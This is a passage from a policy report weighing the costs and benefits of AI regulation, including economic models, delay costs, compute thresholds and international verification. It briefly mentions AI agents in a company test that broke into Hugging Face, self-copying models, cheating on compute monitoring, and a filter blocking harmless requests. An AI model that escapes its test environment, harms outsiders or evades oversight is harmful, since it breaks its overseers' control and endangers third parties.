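These are labour rules, so the percentage doesn't apply to AI, but thresholds in AI laws create the same kind of incentive. Suppose that SB 53 costs a company $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.1% for one with $10 billion, so the burden is heaviest just above the threshold. If the smaller company earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it has to grow by 10% to recover the cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year does that in less than two months, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold, but a slower-growing company might hesitate to cross it.

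Legislators can reduce this effect by adding duties as a company grows. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits for large developers and a further assessment for the very largest. Requiring a licence from developers of every size would favour large firms much more.

### When rules encourage innovation

In 1995 the business scholar Michael Porter and his colleague Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to innovate. Economists distinguish a weak version of this "Porter hypothesis", in which rules cause some innovation, from a strong one, in which the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reviews the research and finds some support for the weak version, while the strong one remains contested.

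Carbon pricing is the clearest example of a law encouraging innovation. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, estimated that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon patenting by the companies it covered by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. A law on AI could similarly create demand for secure test environments and better monitors. It would do so more reliably if it specified the required result, such as no route to the internet, and let companies find the cheapest way to achieve it.

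Tomić and Dragičević, who work at universities in York and Belgrade, also tested the broader claim that European regulation suppresses innovation. They used 4.7 million patent applications to compare Europe with the United States around the privacy law, the European Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. European patenting did not fall after any of them:

| Patents | Growth in the EU | Growth in the US |
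|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, after the GDPR | 23% | 47% |
| The same, higher-quality patents only | 71% | 44% |
| Green technology, after the Green Deal | 20% | 3% |
| Core AI methods, after the AI Act proposal | 98% | 79% |

The AI figures provide almost no evidence about the AI Act's effect. They compare 2016–2020 with 2021 alone, the year the Commission proposed the Act, and companies did not have to comply with its duties for general-purpose models until 2025. Even if European patenting grew, it might have grown more without regulation. The EU also gave green technology and AI large subsidies, and patents measure inventions rather than products people can use.

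Tomić and Dragičević analyzed 33 countries and found that the strictness of regulation explains about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. Divided capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain far more. This suggests that regulation is not the main cause of Europe's lag. However, they measured strictness with a general index of product market regulation, so their analysis cannot isolate the effect of technology laws.

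### What the economic models say

Measuring what a law costs does not settle whether the cost is worth paying. Three theoretical papers address that, each under different conditions.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a productive technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, but if a disaster does occur, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence in the technology's safety grows.

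An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a technology can be withdrawn. Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion a year for two years, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. If nobody can withdraw it, the harm will be $100 billion. Adopting it at once brings in $20 billion and causes an average loss of $20 billion, so the net gain is zero. Waiting a year to find out whether it is harmful leaves an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion, worth $8 billion on average. If users could withdraw the technology after one year if it proved harmful, and this limited the harm to $20 billion, adopting it at once would be worth $14 billion on average, $6 billion more than waiting.

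In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. Companies left to themselves adopt it too fast because they do not bear all the damage. The argument depends on society learning about the danger while it waits. If people learn mainly by using the technology, as supporters of a "try-first" policy believe, they will learn less during a delay.

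In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a more extreme choice, whether to keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone, or to stop it for good. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Jones's rule is to continue as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Growth divided by risk is 10 in this example, and a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to Americans today, so under this rule they should start using the AI.

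As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and at some point they should stop. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists represent with a number called gamma:

| Gamma | Meaning | Years of use before stopping | Total risk of extinction accepted | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every doubling of consumption is equally valuable | 40 | 33% | 55 times today's |
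| 2 | Each further doubling is worth half as much | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times today's |
| 3 | Each further doubling is worth a quarter as much | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 times today's |

If the annual risk is 2%, the first number falls to 5, and in all three cases it is best never to begin. Two people who disagree only about whether the annual risk is 1% or 2% can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also extends life. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, or another 80 with AI's help, could accept almost a 50% risk of immediate death and still expect to gain years. That calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born. The model also includes no way to make AI safer, which is the purpose of most proposed laws. Jones adds that possibility in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), and finds that spending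 at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile under most of the assumptions he tried.

The third paper, *To regulate or not*, by Han and colleagues, models a race in which careless developers move faster but may suffer a setback that costs them everything. Suppose two teams are close to a prize far larger than their ordinary profits, and carelessness makes them 50% faster. Three ranges of risk then call for different policies:

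- If the chance of a setback is below about 33%, the speed is worth the risk, and a law requiring caution makes the developers worse off on average.
- Between about 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to cut corners and take the whole prize. A law helps here.
- Above about 78%, carelessness is so dangerous that the teams avoid it without a law.

Han and colleagues find that in longer races, under some conditions, a government should encourage developers to take more risks. Their main model counts only the developers' gains and losses. When a careless test harms outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in did, a law becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

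### A break-even calculation

As a rough calculation, suppose that delaying AI progress by a year would cost the world $400 billion, so a law that delays it by three months would cost $100 billion. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The law would then break even if it reduced the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%, because that reduction is worth $100 billion on average.

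All these figures are invented, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

| Cost of a year's delay | Length of delay | Cost of a disaster | Reduction in its chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 3 months | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $400 billion | 1 month | $10 trillion | 0.33 points |
| $400 billion | 3 months | $100 trillion | 0.1 points |
| $400 billion | 3 months | $1 trillion | 10 points |
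| $4 trillion | 3 months | $10 trillion | 10 points |
| $4 trillion | 1 year | $10 trillion | 40 points |

Much of the dispute over AI law is about how likely a disaster is without a law, which the table does not show. On the first row's figures, someone who puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.5% would reject a three-month delay even if the law removed all of the risk, while someone who puts it at 10% would accept the delay if the law removed a tenth of the risk.

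People who agree on the danger can still disagree about the law, because they may expect different things from the delay it causes. Three months of testing by skilled evaluators might uncover a serious flaw, but three months in a queue at an understaffed agency would not. A delay that only postpones a disaster is worth much less than one that prevents it.

If each review takes three months and developers can work on the next model in the meantime, the public gets every model three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. The delay gets longer with each model if reviews also hold up work on the next one. A rule against using models internally before approval would probably have that effect.

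Many precautions cause little or no delay. The main cost of reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and checking that a test has no route to the internet is money. On the first row's figures, a precaution that cost the industry $1 billion would break even if it reduced the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Such duties can therefore be justified at a much lower estimate of the danger than a licence or a pause would require.

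### What delay costs patients and users

Drug regulation provides the best evidence of how much people lose when approval is slow. A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

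Slow review has also protected people. In 1960 and 1961 the same agency held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere. The 1992 law kept the review and improved it by paying for more reviewers. An AI regulator with too few evaluators would cause delays without preventing much harm.

Delaying an AI model usually harms users less than delaying a drug with no substitute, because they can keep using the previous model. But if hospitals prevented 800 deaths a year with an existing model and could prevent 1,000 with a new one, a three-month delay would still lead to 50 more deaths, a quarter of the annual difference. The patients who died would probably never know that a better model existed. Victims of a faulty model are easier to identify, so officials may be too willing to delay a good model to avoid approving a bad one.

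Precautions can also burden users after release, such as when Claude Fable 5's new filter blocks a programmer's harmless request. Estimates of compliance spending don't include this burden.

### How accidents slow an industry

Accidents delay innovation too. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects, and regulators suspended the university's gene therapy trials. Funding for the field and interest in it declined for years. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, although technical problems also contributed to the delay.

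The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had a similar effect on the American nuclear industry. Utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. After the accident, regulators imposed expensive new requirements, and they did not authorise construction of a new reactor until 2012.

Sometimes an accident hurts only the company responsible. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, a competitor, kept operating and expanded. Companies are more likely to escape the consequences of a competitor's accident if customers and officials can tell careful companies from careless ones, which gives them a commercial reason to support audits and incident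 reports.

The break-in at Hugging Face has already delayed OpenAI, which paused some training to rebuild its defences. A fair estimate of how much a precaution slows development should therefore subtract the delays it prevents. If a testing rule delays a developer by a month, and an accident would stop its work for three, the rule saves time on average when it reduces the chance of the accident by more than 33 percentage points. A much smaller reduction can justify the rule if we also count the harm to other people.

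## Would one country's law work if others did not follow?

If a law delays a country's developers by three months and a foreign company builds the same model in the meantime, the country loses three months and still faces the danger. The British government made a similar argument in September when it rejected a power to shut down dangerous AI. Developers might also move to a country with looser rules, or rent computers there, while those that stay fall behind rivals, especially in China. Once anyone publishes a model's weights, people in even the strictest country can download them.

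Some analysts think the United States no longer leads China in AI. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he argued that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six- to eight-month lag no longer held. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. If these assessments are right, even a short American delay could put Chinese developers ahead.

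### Where the chips are

Few countries could offer a departing developer enough computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing, so a developer that moved abroad might still have to rent chips from a company that Congress can regulate.

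Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, but it is still big enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the site could complete a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about five weeks. The shortage of chips limits how many such runs Chinese companies can complete and how many customers they can serve.

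### How far Chinese models trail

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

Kimi K3 came closer, but not for long. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at cyberattacks than its general ranking suggested, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

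| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it liked | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts.

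Chinese developers may also depend partly on American progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. If such accusations are correct, slowing the leading American developers would also slow the Chinese developers that rely on their technology.

Published weights are the harder problem for one country's law. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it the best open-weight model. An American ban on publishing weights would not have kept the model from anyone, because Moonshot could still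 have released it from China.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine who has to wait when a developer withholds an AI model's weights. In the main example, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so withholding the weights would delay the defenders more than the sophisticated attackers. It would delay amateur attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. The waiting times are assumptions, and a foreign open-weight model of equal ability would end the wait for everyone.

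### Have companies left or withheld products?

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of these cases, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

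The delays were rarely serious. Britain never waited for the model that led Epoch AI's index, and the EU waited only once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. The companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. In June, however, American export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

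These figures cover products, so they do not show whether any company moved its research. A company can also train a model on rented computers in another country without moving its staff. A law would therefore be easy to avoid if it covered only training done within the country, and much harder to avoid if it applied to every company doing business there.

### Binding foreign developers through their customers

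The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to that market. If a foreign developer earned $400 million a year in profit from European customers, it would do better to comply than to leave as long as compliance cost less than that.

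Europe's rules may protect people elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". This depends on whether a company can limit a precaution to one market. If it trains a model once and sells it everywhere, better security for the model's weights benefits everyone, but the company can switch on a filter for European users alone.

Controlling access to a market gives regulators little power over a developer that releases its model weights for free, and none over a military laboratory. Even if the Act covers models used only internally, as Andrš argues it may in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), a laboratory with no European business would have little reason to obey it.

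Other countries may also copy a law. CSIS sees an "emerging global baseline" in state and foreign legislation. The shared duties, such as publishing a safety framework, are fairly easy to meet, so their spread does not show that other countries would copy a more burdensome one, such as a pause.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later agreed that they should. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt. He notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Governments can find and watch the large sites needed for training, but they would struggle to watch every small cluster.

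No government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model once it has been trained. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett therefore proposes that states ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let developers evade the ban. People could still use existing models.

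He identifies 15 developments that could make such restraint harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could reverse them:

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Developers learn to cheat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to punish violations |
| With difficulty | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics becomes less favourable |
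| Almost impossible | Training becomes more efficient; new methods need less training compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model or releases one; someone releases a model that can sustain and copy itself |

Most of the reversible developments are political. A government can change its mind about inspections, but it cannot recall every copy of a file or make researchers forget a method.

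Barnett recommends five steps: tracking AI chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, tracking what AI systems can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. He expects them to cost relatively little, and they would also help with milder laws, since a licensing authority needs to know who is training large models. But to make chips easier to track, he would limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent from cloud companies instead, which would strengthen the five companies that already own most of the world's AI computing.

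The case for acting early is also hard to test. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to help build a harmful successor, and he accepts that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The argument could therefore justify restrictions at almost any time.

### How a compute threshold loses its force

As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed computing threshold, but better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing and stay below it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about a ninth as many, or 1.1×10^25, after two years.

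| Yearly fall | Operations needed after one year | After two years | H100 chips for a 100-day run after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,200 | 25 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 290 | 12 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 8 | 7 months |

Today the same run would take about 29,000 chips. Suppose states ban training above 10^25 operations to prevent a capability that currently needs 10^26. The ban would work for about two years at the low estimate but only about seven months at the high one. After two years at the high estimate, a single server with eight chips would be enough.

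A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would reach smaller companies and universities, and eventually computing clusters too small to find. Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research. Such limits would face strong First Amendment objections in the United States.

### What states would have to verify

States that agreed to limit training would want proof that their rivals were complying. They would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where the chips were, and whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes computing as the most promising thing to check, because chips are physical and countable, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

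Chip tracking would start with the manufacturer's records and follow each sale. Barnett wants new chips to report their location and stop working if they cannot. Under a system the board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm that it had done so before supplying the computing power.

Inspectors could then visit data centres to count chips and install tamper-detecting meters that record power use and traffic between chips. These records might help distinguish training from inference without exposing the model. Satellites can help find the largest sites, and Epoch AI used satellite images in its estimate for Horinger. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it.

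Chips that have already disappeared seriously weaken any such system. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. If inspectors found 95% of them, the remaining 33,000 would still be enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations. Developers could also rent computers in a country outside the agreement.

States may refuse to let rivals into military data centres, or suspect hidden "backdoors" in the monitoring equipment. The board reports that experts disagree about whether monitoring built into chips could work between rival states. Estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

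Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a file, so the precedent better supports monitoring chips than verifying that a model has been deleted.

There is some interest in AI safety in China. Qiao and colleagues call for countries to coordinate how they evaluate models and verify safety commitments. Their report, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, does not cover military AI. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Claude and GPT could make it easier to find and exploit software flaws, according to ABC News.

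### What one country can do alone

A country can protect itself from its own laboratories without anyone else's agreement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company's test, so an American rule on isolating such tests would have helped regardless of what China did. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stop controls are worth having for the same reason. Requiring developers to guard their models' weights against theft even helps a country stay ahead, because stealing them is a quick way for a rival to catch up.

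Giving defenders early access to a new model can also work in one country, but foreign competition makes it less effective. Suppose defenders take three months on average to put the model to use, and the developer publishes the weights after six. With Commey's figure of 1.05 years for attackers to find a substitute, a defender has about a 74% chance of being ready before attackers have either a substitute or the published weights. If foreign releases cut the attackers' average wait for a substitute to four months, the chance falls to about 55%.

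A country whose developers are ahead could require reviews before release without losing their lead. A 90-day review would shorten a seven-month lead by less than half, and possibly not at all if they kept working on the next model during the review. Requiring approval before internal use would shorten the lead more.

A long pause, a cap on training or a ban on publishing weights depends on other countries adopting it too, because each is meant to keep a capability from existing or spreading anywhere. One country's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, as is also true of companies in a race. Congress could pass such a limit in advance and have it take effect only once China and other countries with frontier developers had accepted the same limit and inspectors could verify compliance.
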